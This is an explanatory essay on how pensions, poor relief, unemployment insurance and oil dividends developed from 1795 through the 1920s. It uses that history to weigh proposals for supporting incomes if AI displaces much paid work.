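# How pensions, unemployment insurance and oil dividends expanded, and what that implies for income after AI displaces labor

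## Entitlements, dividends and the terms used to compare them

Most adults in rich countries live on their own wages, the wages of someone in their household, or benefits funded largely by taxes on wages. In 1880 no country had a compulsory national system of old-age pensions or unemployment insurance. Today nearly everyone in rich countries expects a pension, most employees have some protection if they lose their jobs, and people in a few places, including Alaska and Norway, are supported partly by publicly owned oil wealth.

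Economists sometimes use the phrase post-labor income for what people would live on if most could no longer earn a living by working. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) describes a severe case and a milder one of how AI could affect income. In the severe case, AI takes many people's jobs, and anyone who had little savings when that happened is left with no means of support. In the milder case, plenty of well-paid jobs remain, but a much larger share of all income goes to the owners of capital and inequality rises. Both would also strain existing benefits, because taxes on wages pay for so much of them. Most proposals for providing post-labor income extend things some government already does, so the history of pensions, unemployment insurance and oil dividends is the closest thing to a trial of them.

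### What the terms mean

An entitlement is a payment that anyone can claim if they meet rules set in law, without legislators having to approve the money each year. Social Security, the US public pension, is an entitlement. A worker who has contributed for enough years and reached the qualifying age gets the amount set by a formula. US rental vouchers for poor families are not an entitlement, because Congress votes a sum each year, and once it runs out, eligible families go on a waiting list.

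Entitlements differ in who qualifies for them. Means-tested benefits, such as Britain's Pension Credit, which tops up the incomes of poor pensioners, go only to people with low income or few assets. Social insurance covers people who have made compulsory contributions, usually out of their wages. German employees and their employers together pay 18.6 percent of wages, up to a ceiling, into the public pension, and an employee's pension depends on how much she earned and for how long. A universal benefit goes to everyone in a broad group, such as all residents or all old people, whatever their income.

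The German pension is pay-as-you-go, which means that today's contributions pay today's benefits and are mostly not saved. Money from employers goes out to pensioners almost at once, with a top-up from general taxes, and the reserve would cover only weeks of payments. A pay-as-you-go system can therefore start paying people who never had time to save, but it depends on there being enough wages to levy.

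A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund that a state owns. Its income comes from shares, bonds and property, so it has no such dependence. Norway's fund, which holds the country's oil revenue, is the usual example. A citizen dividend is an equal cash payment to residents from public wealth or its returns, such as the yearly check Alaska sends its residents from oil money. A state can have a fund without paying a dividend. Trammell and Ho point out that Norway's fund helps pay for public services, while Alaska's pays cash to individuals.

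Two further terms come from the debate about AI, and the policies they describe have been tried less. Universal basic income, or UBI, is a regular cash payment to everyone, without a means test or work requirement; no country pays one high enough to live on. Universal basic capital, or UBC, gives each person income-producing assets instead of, or as well as, cash. Trammell and Ho arrange the proposals by how much control each gives citizens over capital. Under a UBI, citizens have only their votes in elections, and rely on the state to keep taxing firms. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state is also a shareholder, so it can vote on how a company behaves and can collect dividends even if the company moves abroad. UBC gives those shareholder rights to individuals. The historical record offers some evidence on whether the extra control makes the income safer.

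### How many people a benefit covers, and whether it lasts

A benefit is durable if it survives changes of government and budget crises with its real value largely intact. Some benefits with universal coverage have not lasted, and others have lasted without it. People who argue for universal programs still often treat coverage and durability as one property, reasoning sensibly that if everyone receives a payment, everyone has a reason to defend it. Political scientists use the term policy feedback for the ways a program changes later politics, for example by creating voters who defend it.

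| Benefit | Who gets it | What became of it | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand Superannuation | Everyone from age 65 who meets a residence rule, rich or poor | In payment since 1977; a surcharge on better-off pensioners lasted from 1985 to 1998; the starting age rose from 60 to 65 | Universal and durable |
| Child Trust Fund, Britain | Nearly every child born from September 2002, as a state deposit in an investment account | A new government closed it to children born after the start of January 2011 | Universal but fragile |
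| Alaska's oil dividend | Nearly all residents | Still in payment, but the amount depends on a yearly political decision | Universal but fragile |
| Earned Income Tax Credit, United States | Working households with low incomes | In payment since 1975; Congress has enlarged it several times, and its value follows prices | Narrow but durable |

Four cases are too few to establish causes, but the details are suggestive. When the British government closed the Child Trust Fund, the oldest account holders were eight. They could not vote, and nobody could withdraw the money until the child turned 18, so even after a decade of near-complete coverage, hardly any adults would have benefited. New Zealand's pension goes to people who vote, and younger voters can expect to collect it themselves. The American tax credit goes to a narrower group, but politicians of both parties have been able to defend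 it as a reward for work. That defense would be much weaker in an economy with little paid work, and the credit would be worth much less, since a household with no earnings gets nothing.

The table also shows why the definition of "durable" needs the clause about real value. Alaska has never abolished its dividend, but a benefit can remain in law for decades while legislators or inflation reduce its value, which would matter to anyone who had to live on it.

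### The size of public benefits and of wages

Peter Lindert's *Growing Public* (2004) estimates government spending on welfare, unemployment benefits, pensions, health and housing subsidies from 1880 onward. In the median of today's rich countries, this spending was about 0.3 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) in 1880 and still under 2 percent in 1930, when Germany, far ahead of most others, spent nearly 5 percent. By 1960 the median was about 10 percent, according to figures from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The average across OECD members, which are mostly rich countries, is now roughly 21 percent.

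These figures are not fully comparable, because the OECD counts more kinds of spending than Lindert could for the early years, its membership has grown, and some figures are averages while others are medians. But these differences could not account for a rise from a third of one percent of GDP to a fifth. By these figures, over half of the increase since 1930 came after 1960, in peacetime, as pension systems matured, populations aged and health care grew more expensive. This contradicts the common impression that the Depression and the Second World War produced the modern welfare state more or less complete.

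Wages are still the much larger source of income. The labor share is the part of national income paid for work, including employer-provided benefits, and the capital share is the rest. In the United States, the labor share fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019, according to official figures used in *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026). But in the eleven other industrialized countries in the paper, the labor share rose slightly on average between 1995 and 2021.

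Wages can rise while the labor share falls, because the average hourly wage equals the labor share multiplied by output per hour. Output per hour had to rise by about 16 percent to offset the American decline, and it rose by much more over those 32 years. Autor and Kausik argue that automation that lowers the labor share can also raise output enough to leave wages higher than they would otherwise have been. They prove that, in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labor share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker. They estimate that the actual share is above that level in all twelve countries, and that its decline contributed about a sixth of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

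The result is about average wages, so workers in particular trades could still suffer large losses. It also assumes competitive markets. If a falling labor share reflects market power or rent (income above what is needed to keep an asset or firm in its present use, as with cheaply extracted oil), Autor and Kausik would expect wages to fall, with no offsetting gain. In an economy where a few AI companies collected much of the income, the falling share might well reflect market power or rent. Estimates from decades when machines replaced some tasks are also weak evidence about a period when they replaced most of them.

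### What AI has done to employment so far

The most cited evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which tracked between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at American firms that use the payroll company ADP. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. The paper found no sign of displacement across the economy.

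Workers aged 22 to 25 have fared worse. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). This shortfall was 15 percent in data to July 2025. It comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and very little from dismissals. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and do not appear where they mostly use it as an aid.

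It is still unclear how much of this AI caused. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and caution that the gap shrinks after they adjust for education, that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and that it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it persists when they leave out technology firms. Iscenko and Millet (2026) had argued that the diagnosis in an earlier version of the paper was flawed. Facius and Iacono (2026), in *Labor Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found only small and statistically insignificant effects on young workers in exposed jobs. When they ran their analysis with a false, earlier start date for AI, they found larger effects for most age groups than with the true date, as one would expect if at least part of the decline was already under way.

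French data look more like the American data. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post of October 2026, that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in the occupations most exposed to AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that such hiring fell 28 percent in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and March 2026, compared with 7.5 percent in the least exposed, and that the exposed occupations were hiring about 75,000 fewer people aged 21 to 29 a year. But young people in those occupations were also leaving permanent jobs less often, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere. Some of the fall in hiring may therefore have happened because fewer people left and fewer jobs needed filling.

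In Canada the pattern is the opposite. Statistics Canada found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). The hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4 to 3.3 percent in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2 to 3 percent in jobs where AI could substitute for the worker. Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the study, pointed to tariffs, immigration and the aftermath of the pandemic as other possible explanations. Bank of Canada economists did find that since 2019 unemployment risk had risen for workers in highly exposed occupations relative to other workers. They attributed this mainly to difficulty finding a job, since rates of losing or leaving one had stayed about equal.

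The studies use different age bands, measures of exposure and outcomes, so they may conflict less than they seem to. Most of them fit the interpretation that some occupations have become harder for young people to enter for several reasons, including AI, though how much AI contributes is unknown. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), is similarly cautious, concluding that too little time has passed and firms' use of AI is still too modest to determine the total effect.

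Even a modest effect of this form is hard for social insurance to handle, because unemployment insurance generally requires a record of past work. Someone dismissed after ten years has that record, but a graduate who cannot find a job usually does not, and so gets nothing.

Most forecasts of AI's effect on employment are mild. Genre and Parpais report that French businesses, in a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms in early 2026, expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the following three years. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has warned of unemployment of 10 to 20 percent within five years. But *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from May 2026, reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which economists forecast unemployment of around 5 percent. Even assuming that AI advances rapidly, they forecast only 6 percent, in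 both 2030 and 2050.

The unemployment rate is a poor guide here, however, because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. In the rapid scenario, the same economists' forecasts for labor-force participation in 2050 (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one) range from roughly 45 to 65 percent. They disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how capable AI would become. With unemployment at 6 percent, about 61 in every 100 adults would have a job at the top of that range, close to the recent American level, and about 42 at the bottom. Some of a fall that large would come from more people retiring as the population ages, and a pension system would already cover them. The rest would be working-age adults who are not looking for a job, and unemployment insurance does not pay them.

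## From poor relief to the first old-age pensions, 1795–1914

England in the early nineteenth century is one of the closest historical parallels to what people fear from AI. Machines were displacing many skilled workers, and public relief already supported people of working age. Parliament restricted that relief in 1834, while the displacement was still under way, and did not create a national pension until 1908. Lost work therefore does not always lead to more generous benefits.

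### Parish relief and the bread scale of 1795

From 1601, English law made each parish, the basic unit of local government, responsible for its own poor. Parish officers levied a property tax, the poor rate, and used it to support people with no other means. For the first century and a half, most of these people were old, orphaned or widowed, according to the economic historian George Boyer. After about 1750 recipients became younger, and in the rural south and east the share who were men rose from about a third in 1760 to nearly two thirds in 1820.

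On 6 May 1795, when bread was very expensive, magistrates in Berkshire met at Speenhamland and set a minimum weekly income for households, whether or not the head of the household had work. The minimum depended on the price of bread and the size of the family. When a standard large loaf cost one shilling, a man was to have 3 shillings a week for himself and 1s 6d (one shilling and sixpence, with twelve pence to the shilling) for his wife and for each child. A couple with two children were therefore due 7s 6d, which rose to 9s 6d if the loaf cost 1s 4d. The parish topped up the family's earnings to the minimum, as a means-tested income guarantee would today, so a family on relief that earned an extra shilling lost a shilling of relief.

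Boyer notes that the Berkshire scale was not the first of its kind and that parishes typically used such scales only in years of high food prices, though later writers often call the whole system "Speenhamland". Weekly allowances for laborers with four or more young children and payments to farm workers who had no work in winter were also widespread in the south and east.

Poor relief was expensive for the time. Real spending on relief per head more than doubled between about 1750 and 1803, and relief peaked at 2.7 percent of GDP in 1818–20, about nine times the share that the median rich country spent on all its social programs in 1880. In 1802–03 parishes supported 11 percent of the population in England and Wales, and 23 percent in Sussex. *Poor relief before the Welfare State* (Lindert, 1998) found that richer countries gave the poor a larger share of national income than poorer countries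 did, but that this share did not keep rising as incomes grew over the nineteenth century, and in England and Wales it fell.

### Why farmers wanted their laborers on relief

England spent far more on relief than its neighbors between 1795 and 1834, but not much more before or after. Hardship explains some of the rise. In fifteen southern grain-growing counties, the real wages of farm laborers fell by about 19 percent between the late 1760s and 1795, and the decline of hand spinning took away much of what their wives and children had earned. Boyer argues that the rest of the rise came from the interests of the people who ran the parishes.

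He explains the mechanism in an essay for Econlib. Taxpayers elected the parish vestry, which administered relief, and large property holders had up to six votes each. In most rural parishes this put farmers who hired labor in control. Grain farmers needed many workers at harvest and few in winter, but if they simply let people go in the autumn, some would find work in a town and not come back. A farmer could prevent this by hiring laborers for the whole year or by paying harvest wages high enough to last until spring, but either way he bore the full cost. It was cheaper to lay laborers off in winter and let the parish support them, because shopkeepers, artisans and farmers who worked their own land also paid the poor rate and so covered part of his wage bill. If the hiring farmers paid, say, 60 percent of a parish's poor rate, every pound of winter relief saved them eight shillings, or 40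 percent of the cost of supporting the worker themselves.

The royal commission that reported on the poor laws in 1834 wrote that relief let farmers "dismiss and resume their labourers according to their daily or even hourly want". Allen, an economic historian, argues that relief kept men in the countryside who would otherwise have moved to the towns.

The geography fits this explanation. Fewer able-bodied men received relief in the livestock districts of the north and west, where farms needed roughly the same number of hands all year. But laborers in the south were also poorer, and the historian Steven King attributes the regional gap to different local attitudes toward welfare. The timing is harder to explain by poverty or local attitudes. Spending fell steeply once the 1834 law weakened the farmers' control, and Boyer finds no matching fall in poverty.

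If this is right, one of the most generous relief systems of its day depended partly on the farmers who paid for it expecting to need the recipients' labor again by August. That is an uncomfortable precedent for an economy where AI does most of the work, because an employer who has permanently replaced a worker has no such reason to pay. But parishes also paid relief for other reasons, and had supported widows and the very old for two centuries without expecting to need their labor at harvest. In 1696, when people like these made up most of the recipients, relief cost slightly less than 1 percent of national income. That figure gives a rough sense of how much support existed without the farmers' self-interest, though self-interest doesn't explain the whole increase to the later peak, since poverty had increased too.

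### The law of 1834

By the 1820s Britain's best-known economists opposed the system. Thomas Malthus argued that relief discouraged saving and encouraged people to have children they could not support, and both he and David Ricardo wanted to abolish it gradually. In 1830–31 farm laborers across the south rioted, partly against threshing machines that had taken away their winter work. The government appointed a royal commission in 1832, and two of its members, Nassau Senior and Edwin Chadwick, wrote its report.

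The royal commissioners recommended keeping poor relief, and they accepted that a civilized society should help people who could not get a living. Their complaint was about people who could work. For them, the commissioners proposed "less eligibility", the principle that life on relief had to be worse than the life of the lowest-paid independent laborer. Able-bodied people and their families would get relief only inside a workhouse. In 1834 Parliament passed the Poor Law Amendment Act, which put a central commission in charge and provided for grouping parishes into larger unions.

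Real spending on poor relief per head fell by 43 percent between 1831 and 1841, and relief dropped from 2.0 to 1.1 percent of GDP. Only about 15 percent of people receiving relief in 1841 lived in a workhouse, largely because keeping them there cost more than giving them money at home. The workhouse saved money mainly by discouraging people from applying. Historians disagree about how far the new rules ended cash relief for able-bodied men. National statistics suggest that it had nearly disappeared by 1850, but Lynn Hollen Lees found that in three London parishes and six provincial towns around that date, most working-age men on relief still received it outside the workhouse.

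The cut came two years after the Reform Act of 1832 extended the vote to much of the middle class, including men in the towns who occupied property worth £10 a year. The new voters paid poor rates and mostly did not expect to need relief. *Suffering from Suffrage* (2021) uses case studies of England, Denmark, Norway and Prussia to argue that where tax-financed relief existed well before mass democracy, extending the vote at first reduced social spending. One method was to make people give up civil and political rights in exchange for relief. The Reform Act did this in the towns by barring men who had taken parish relief in the past year from registering to vote.

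Evidence from local government supports the same conclusion. In *The retrenchment hypothesis and the extension of the franchise*, Aidt, Daunton and Dutta (2010) compared spending on health-related amenities in English and Welsh towns in 1868, 1871 and 1886. They found a U-shaped relationship: spending was lower where the local electorate had widened somewhat and higher again where it had widened further. They link the lower spending to middle-class taxpayers getting the vote.

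The two-year gap is only limited evidence that the new voters caused the reform. The government appointed its commission in early 1832, before the Reform Act became law, so the inquiry cannot have been a response to them. Relief had also fallen from 2.7 percent of GDP in 1821 to 2.0 percent in 1831, under the old electorate. *Suffering from Suffrage* draws a firmer conclusion from this sequence than I would. I think the new electorate made the cuts easier to pass and harder to reverse, but the cost of relief and the riots would probably have produced some reform anyway.

 

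Who controlled relief locally may have mattered more than who elected Parliament. Senior and Chadwick reported parishes where relief had cut rents by half or more, a loss borne by landowners rather than their tenant farmers. Chapman (2020), in *Democracy, Redistribution, and Inequality*, describes how landowners took control of relief spending after 1832, helped by extra votes for property, open ballots and seats for unelected magistrates. An 1894 reform removed these advantages, and Chapman finds that relief spending then rose more in the more unequal districts. On this evidence, relief shrank when control passed from people who gained from it to people who only paid for it, and grew when poorer voters gained a say.

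### The handloom weavers

While Parliament was cutting relief, cotton weavers were losing their trade. Machines had already taken over the spinning that women did at home. In an 1828 account reprinted by Internet History Sourcebooks, the cloth manufacturer William Radcliffe recalled that the poor rate in his district had been almost nominal until families had to throw out their spinning wheels. Weavers at first benefited from the same machines, because more of them were needed to weave the cheap yarn. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, estimates that the number of handloom weavers rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. Between 1793 and 1817 they earned on average 93 percent more than they would have if their pay had kept its earlier relation to a building laborer's.

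Hand weavers' high pay helped to destroy their trade. The first commercial power loom was slower than a good weaver, and Allen calculates that it could compete only because weavers had become so expensive. Inventors then improved it. Power looms wove 10 percent of Britain's cotton cloth in 1820, 55 percent in 1832 and 95 percent in 1845.

Weavers' incomes collapsed well before their numbers did. In 1832 there were still 227,000 weavers, only 5 percent below the peak, although machines already wove more than half the cloth. Counting jobs at that point would have revealed little of the power loom's harm. By 1845 only 60,000 weavers were left.

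The Open University's *‘Alas Poor Weavers’* describes the hand weavers of east Lancashire, who made up about 40 percent of the population. A weaver could earn up to 23 shillings a week at the start of the century, but only 5 to 8 in 1826. Even in better years, many had relied on the parish to top up their wages. They tried strikes and petitions for a minimum wage, and in April 1826, during a severe depression, they spent four days breaking power looms. The government refused to provide relief, saying it would encourage employers to pay even less. Southern farmers had used relief to pay lower wages for decades, which had given the people in charge there a reason to keep it going.

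In 1831 Lancashire spent 4.4 shillings per head on poor relief, the least of the fifteen counties for which Boyer gives figures, while Sussex spent 19.3. Lancashire had less poverty overall because it had growing factories and higher wages, so the comparison does not prove that weavers got less than equally poor farm laborers. But relief spending was clearly not highest where machines were displacing the most people. Resistance in the industrial north delayed the new poor law in several cities but did not stop it.

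Workers in general did poorly too. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) reports that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by only 12 percent. Real wages did not rise between 1800 and 1830. Capital's share of national income grew from about 20 percent in the late eighteenth century to over 40 percent by the middle of the nineteenth. In Allen's model, new technology raised the demand for capital and therefore profits, and capitalists reinvested much of what they earned. Once there was enough capital to make full use of the technology, wages started to catch up. Real wages rose by 123 percent between 1840 and 1900, while output per worker rose by 90 percent.

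Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, disputes part of this. He agrees that the purchasing power of wages grew more slowly than output per worker. But wages measured against the prices of the goods workers produced kept pace with productivity, so by his figures labor's share of income barely changed. The two measures diverged because the goods workers bought became more expensive relative to the goods they made. If Crafts is right, this period is a poor example of technology shifting income from labor to capital. It is still an example of living standards lagging behind output for about two generations, and the averages hide much worse outcomes in some trades. By mid-century, a building laborer in Lancashire earned three to four times as much as a handloom weaver.

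The eventual recovery depended on employers elsewhere needing more workers, not on public benefits, which were shrinking. It came too late for a weaver who had learned the trade in 1800.

### Four pension laws, 1889–1908

The first national pensions went to people employers had little use for, so they are a useful test of the idea that payers support only those whose labor they want. Germany funded its pension through compulsory contributions, while Denmark, New Zealand and Britain used taxes and paid only poor people of good character.

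| Law | Age | Who qualified | Who paid | Amount a year | Early recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1889 | 70 | Manual workers and lower-paid employees with 30 years of contributions | Workers and employers equally, plus a state subsidy | 106 to 191 marks (about £5 to £9) | About 133,000 in 1891 |
| Denmark, 1891 | 60 | Needy people of good character | Local and national taxes | Set locally; about £7 on average in 1907–08 | Roughly 40,000 in the first years, with dependents |
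| New Zealand, 1898 | 65 | People with low income and few assets, good character and 25 years' residence | National taxes | Up to £18 | About 7,400 by March 1899 |
| Britain, 1908 | 70 | People with low income, good character and 20 years' residence | National taxes | Up to £13 (5 shillings a week) | About 647,000 by March 1909 |

The German parliament, the Reichstag, passed its old-age insurance law on 24 May 1889, and it took effect in 1891. According to NZETC's *Old Age Insurance in Germany*, a pamphlet from the 1890s, the law applied to wage earners, clerks, apprentices and other employees earning less than the equivalent of £100 a year. It covered around 11 million of Germany's roughly 49 million people. Contributions were 1.7 percent of wages.

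The German state paid a flat 50 marks a year toward each pension, according to a study for the American Committee on Economic Security, which designed the US Social Security program in the 1930s. Officials had considered splitting the cost equally between workers, employers and the state, which is how Deutschlandmuseum's *The origin of statutory retirement insurance* loosely describes the scheme. They decided against it because paying a third of every pension would have given the most state money to the best-paid workers. The flat payment made up 47 percent of the lowest old-age pension and 26 percent of the highest, so the scheme redistributed a little toward the poor even though it tied benefits to earnings.

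Writers often play down the German pension by pointing out that life expectancy was about 40. That figure reflects how many children died. Of those who reached 20, around three in ten could expect to reach 70, according to German life tables of the period. The age limit was still severe, and only about one in ten Germans over 70 drew the pension in its first year. That it paid anyone at all so soon was due to a transitional rule, which gave older workers credit for jobs they had held before the scheme began. For most workers the disability pension in the same law mattered more, because it was available at any age after five years of contributions. By 1914 it had about ten times as many recipients. (The story that Germany chose 65 because it was Bismarck's age is a myth, as the Social Security Administration's *Otto von Bismarck* points out. He was 74 when the law passed, and the age came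 down to 65 only in 1916.)

Denmark's 1891 law created relief for the old outside the ordinary poor law. Local authorities decided how much each person needed, and the state refunded half the cost. People qualified only if they had received no poor relief in the previous ten years. The amounts were modest, but about 71,000 people were receiving this relief by 1907–08.

New Zealand set a national maximum pension of £18 a year, or nearly 7 shillings a week, and paid less to people with other income or property. Applicants had to show that they had led a sober and reputable life for five years, and the law excluded Chinese and other Asian residents. By 1900 about a third of New Zealanders over 65 were receiving the pension.

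The British pension started on 1 January 1909. People with incomes of up to £21 a year got the full 5 shillings a week, and the amount tapered to nothing at £31 10s. The law excluded anyone who had been in prison within ten years or had habitually failed to work and, for the first two years, anyone who had recently taken poor relief. Even so, about half of people over 70 qualified. Five shillings was not enough to live on. Seebohm Rowntree, who surveyed poverty in York in 1899, had put the minimum for a single person at about 7 shillings.

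The three tax-financed pensions required no contributions, so they could support people who had never earned a regular wage. Most British pensioners were women. A German housewife or widow with no record of insured work had no old-age pension of her own. None of the four systems was universal, but each gave people a claim under rules known in advance, which parish relief had never reliably done.

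### Did the German laws win workers from socialism?

Bismarck was open about his motives. Deutschlandmuseum's *Health insurance!* describes insurance against sickness, accidents and old age as the carrot and a law against socialist organizations as the stick. When opponents in the Reichstag accused him of socialism in 1881, he replied, "Call it socialism or whatever you like. It is the same to me." He believed that workers who expected a pension would be more contented and easier to govern.

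In the 1887 election the Social Democrats won 763,000 votes, or 10.1 percent. In February 1890, nine months after the pension law passed, they won 1.43 million, or 19.7 percent, more than any other party. If Bismarck meant to reduce the socialist vote, he had not succeeded by then, and he lost office a month later.

The February 1890 election is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody had yet received a pension and only the sickness and accident schemes had been running long enough to change anyone's mind. Voters were also angry about expensive food, and the law against socialist organizations may have won the Social Democrats sympathy. Nobody knows how the party would have done without the insurance laws. The 1912 election is stronger evidence, because workers had by then lived with the pension for two decades and the Social Democrats still took more than a third of the vote. Some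 historians reply that the party had meanwhile become less revolutionary, which was arguably closer to what Bismarck needed, though it is hard to say how much insurance had to do with that.

A policy can fail at the purpose for which it was adopted, so fear of socialism remains a good explanation of why Germany acted first. It is much less convincing for Denmark, New Zealand and Britain. Socialists held only a handful of seats in the Danish parliament in 1891, and New Zealand had no socialist party of any importance. In Britain the Liberals lost two by-elections to Labour and socialist candidates in the summer of 1907, but their finance minister, H. H. Asquith, had already announced in April that he was preparing for pensions.

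### Votes, employers and the failure of older forms of support

The breadth of the electorate does not explain the order in which the four countries acted. New Zealand, where women had voted since 1893, had the widest electorate but came third. Germany let nearly all men over 25 vote for the Reichstag, but the chancellor answered to the emperor and did not need a majority there to stay in office. Votes may explain the form of the laws better than their timing. In Britain and Denmark, a man could lose his vote by taking poor relief but not by taking the new pension, so politicians who introduced pensions created a group of voters with a reason to defend them.

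Employers had a smaller stake in pensions than English farmers once had in winter relief. Some large German industrialists backed compulsory accident insurance, which protected them from lawsuits, but a pension at 70 did little to help them retain workers. Danish farmers were interested in pensions mainly because of taxes. The historian Peter Baldwin argued in *The Politics of Social Solidarity* (1990) that they wanted to move the cost of the old poor from local land taxes to national taxes, much of which fell on consumers in the towns. Like English farmers in 1800, Danish farmers in 1891 were getting other people to share a cost, but they didn't need the recipients' labor. So people can have an interest in funding a benefit for those who no longer work, if they already support them and want to pay less.

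The pensions' low cost also helped. At £13 each, 647,000 British pensions cost at most £8.4 million a year, or about 0.4 percent of national income. Poor relief at its peak had taken nearly seven times that share. A benefit for displaced workers of all ages would have cost far more than the pensions.

In Britain, the best-supported explanation is that the older arrangements were failing the old. The poor law had once worked as a kind of pension. Between the 1840s and the 1860s, according to *Poor Law, New*, it made regular payments to a large share of people over 70 in much of rural England, though often not enough to live on. In the 1870s local officials, encouraged by central government and charities, set out to end payments outside the workhouse, and the number of people receiving them fell by a third in five years. By the end of the century many of the poor would do almost anything to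 avoid applying. In York in 1900, the number of people on relief was less than half the number Rowntree found in the worst poverty. Even so, Charles Booth, studying the aged poor in the 1890s, found that nearly three in ten people over 65 had been on relief within a year. The pension of 1908 gave some rural families back the kind of support their grandparents had received in the 1850s.

Workers insured themselves against sickness and funeral costs through mutual associations called friendly societies, and few members ever needed poor relief. But the poorest could not afford the dues, and few women belonged. As members lived longer, many drew sick pay for years, in effect as a pension, which the societies had not accounted for when setting dues. The societies' leaders nevertheless resisted a contributory state scheme for a long time because it would have competed with them for workers' weekly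 contributions. A tax-financed pension avoided that conflict and could also start paying people who were already old.

German sickness funds also had limited reach. They suited townspeople who earned cash each week, as Smithsonian Magazine's *Bismarck tried to end socialisms grip* (2017) explains, while farm workers and servants often received food and lodging and had little to contribute. The 1883 sickness law did not require workers paid in kind to join. Contributory insurance developed alongside regular money wages and reached people without them late or not at all.

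Britain's ban on pensions for people who had recently received poor relief lapsed at the end of 1910, and by March 1911 the country had more than 900,000 pensioners. Later that year the same Liberal government added sickness insurance and, for a few trades, unemployment insurance. The official count of people on poor relief fell from 886,000 in 1911 to 748,000 in 1914, as old people moved from parish relief to a pension they could collect at the post office.

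## Unemployment insurance, 1901–2026

In 1911, Britain adopted the first compulsory national unemployment insurance scheme, 22 years after Germany adopted a compulsory pension. Only 27 countries had introduced unemployment benefits by 1950, according to *Unemployment insurance in the Global South since 1950* (Obinger and Schmitt, 2021), and about half the world's countries still have none.

### Why joblessness was harder to insure than old age

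Unemployment is harder to insure than house fires because layoffs tend to happen at the same time. Fires in different towns rarely coincide, so an insurer can cover them with modest premiums. In a slump, the number of claimants rises while the number of contributors falls, and early critics of unemployment insurance pointed out that nobody could predict slumps well enough to set the right contribution.

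Claims were also hard to check, because an unemployment office has to find out why someone lost his job and whether he is really looking for another, while a pension office has to establish his age. In 1904 the director of a Swiss life insurance company argued that workers or employers caused most unemployment deliberately. Swiss cities had already had bad experiences with unemployment insurance. Bern's voluntary fund, opened in 1893 to cover unemployment in winter, attracted mainly building workers and unskilled laborers, who expected to be idle every winter, and the city had to rescue it with public money. Compulsory insurance can solve that problem by bringing in people with safe jobs, but skilled workers often objected to paying for a risk they thought they did not face.

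Many employers worried instead that a weekly benefit would let laborers without savings hold out for a better wage rather than take the first one on offer. They also feared that the money would end up in unions' strike funds. The English farmers of 1800 had wanted their laborers on relief, but those farmers ran the parish and could stop a man's relief at harvest time. No employer would have that power over a national insurance fund.

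### City subsidies to union funds

Trade unions had been paying benefits to their jobless members for decades, but members' dues alone could not finance much. In 1901 the Belgian city of Ghent began supplementing these benefits with public money. Union officers usually knew which members had lost their jobs and where there were vacancies, and they had a reason to be strict about claims because part of each payment came from union funds. Employers were less hostile because they did not have to contribute.

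France adopted this "Ghent system" nationally in 1905, Norway in 1906 and Denmark in 1907. It reached few people at first, largely because the unskilled workers most likely to lose their jobs seldom belonged to a union. The Norwegian funds covered about 9,000 workers in 1907 and the French funds about 50,000 in 1913. But the subsidy gave people a reason to join a union. Denmark, Sweden and Finland, which kept union-linked funds, have long had some of the world's highest rates of union membership. This is a clear example of policy feedback, although strong unions also helped keep the funds in place.

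### Britain's scheme and the unemployment of the 1920s

Britain's 1911 law covered about 2.25 million workers in building, shipbuilding, engineering and a few other trades where employment rose and fell with the seasons and the business cycle. A worker and his employer each paid 2½ pence a week, and the state added a third of their combined contribution. An unemployed worker could draw seven shillings a week for up to 15 weeks a year, limited to one week of benefit for every five weeks he had paid in.

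Seven shillings is 84 pence, so it took the contributions of nearly 13 people in work to support one person out of work. Leaving aside administrative costs, the fund could balance only if no more than about 7 percent of its members were drawing benefits at any one time.

State labor exchanges, which had opened in 1910 to match workers with vacancies, checked claims. Claimants had to register at one and lost their benefit if they refused a suitable job. But they could refuse a job left vacant by a strike or one that paid less than the usual local wage, so the law somewhat strengthened workers' bargaining position, as employers had feared.

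In 1916 Parliament extended unemployment insurance to 1.4 million more workers, mainly in munitions. After the war the government gave jobless former soldiers a temporary "out-of-work donation", which required no contributions and paid more than the insurance did. A 1920 law replaced this system and extended insurance to over 11 million workers. The main groups left out were farm workers and domestic servants. The law took effect that November, as the postwar boom was ending. In 1921 about 17 percent of insured workers were unemployed.

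Many unemployed workers soon used up the benefits they had paid for, and many others had barely begun to contribute. Ministers did not want to send recent soldiers to the poor law, so from 1921 Parliament allowed payments beyond what people's contributions had earned. Governments renewed these payments under several names for a decade, and the insurance fund borrowed from the Treasury to cover them. Officials meanwhile became stricter, requiring claimants to prove that they were "genuinely seeking work" and refusing nearly three million claims on that ground between 1921 and 1930.

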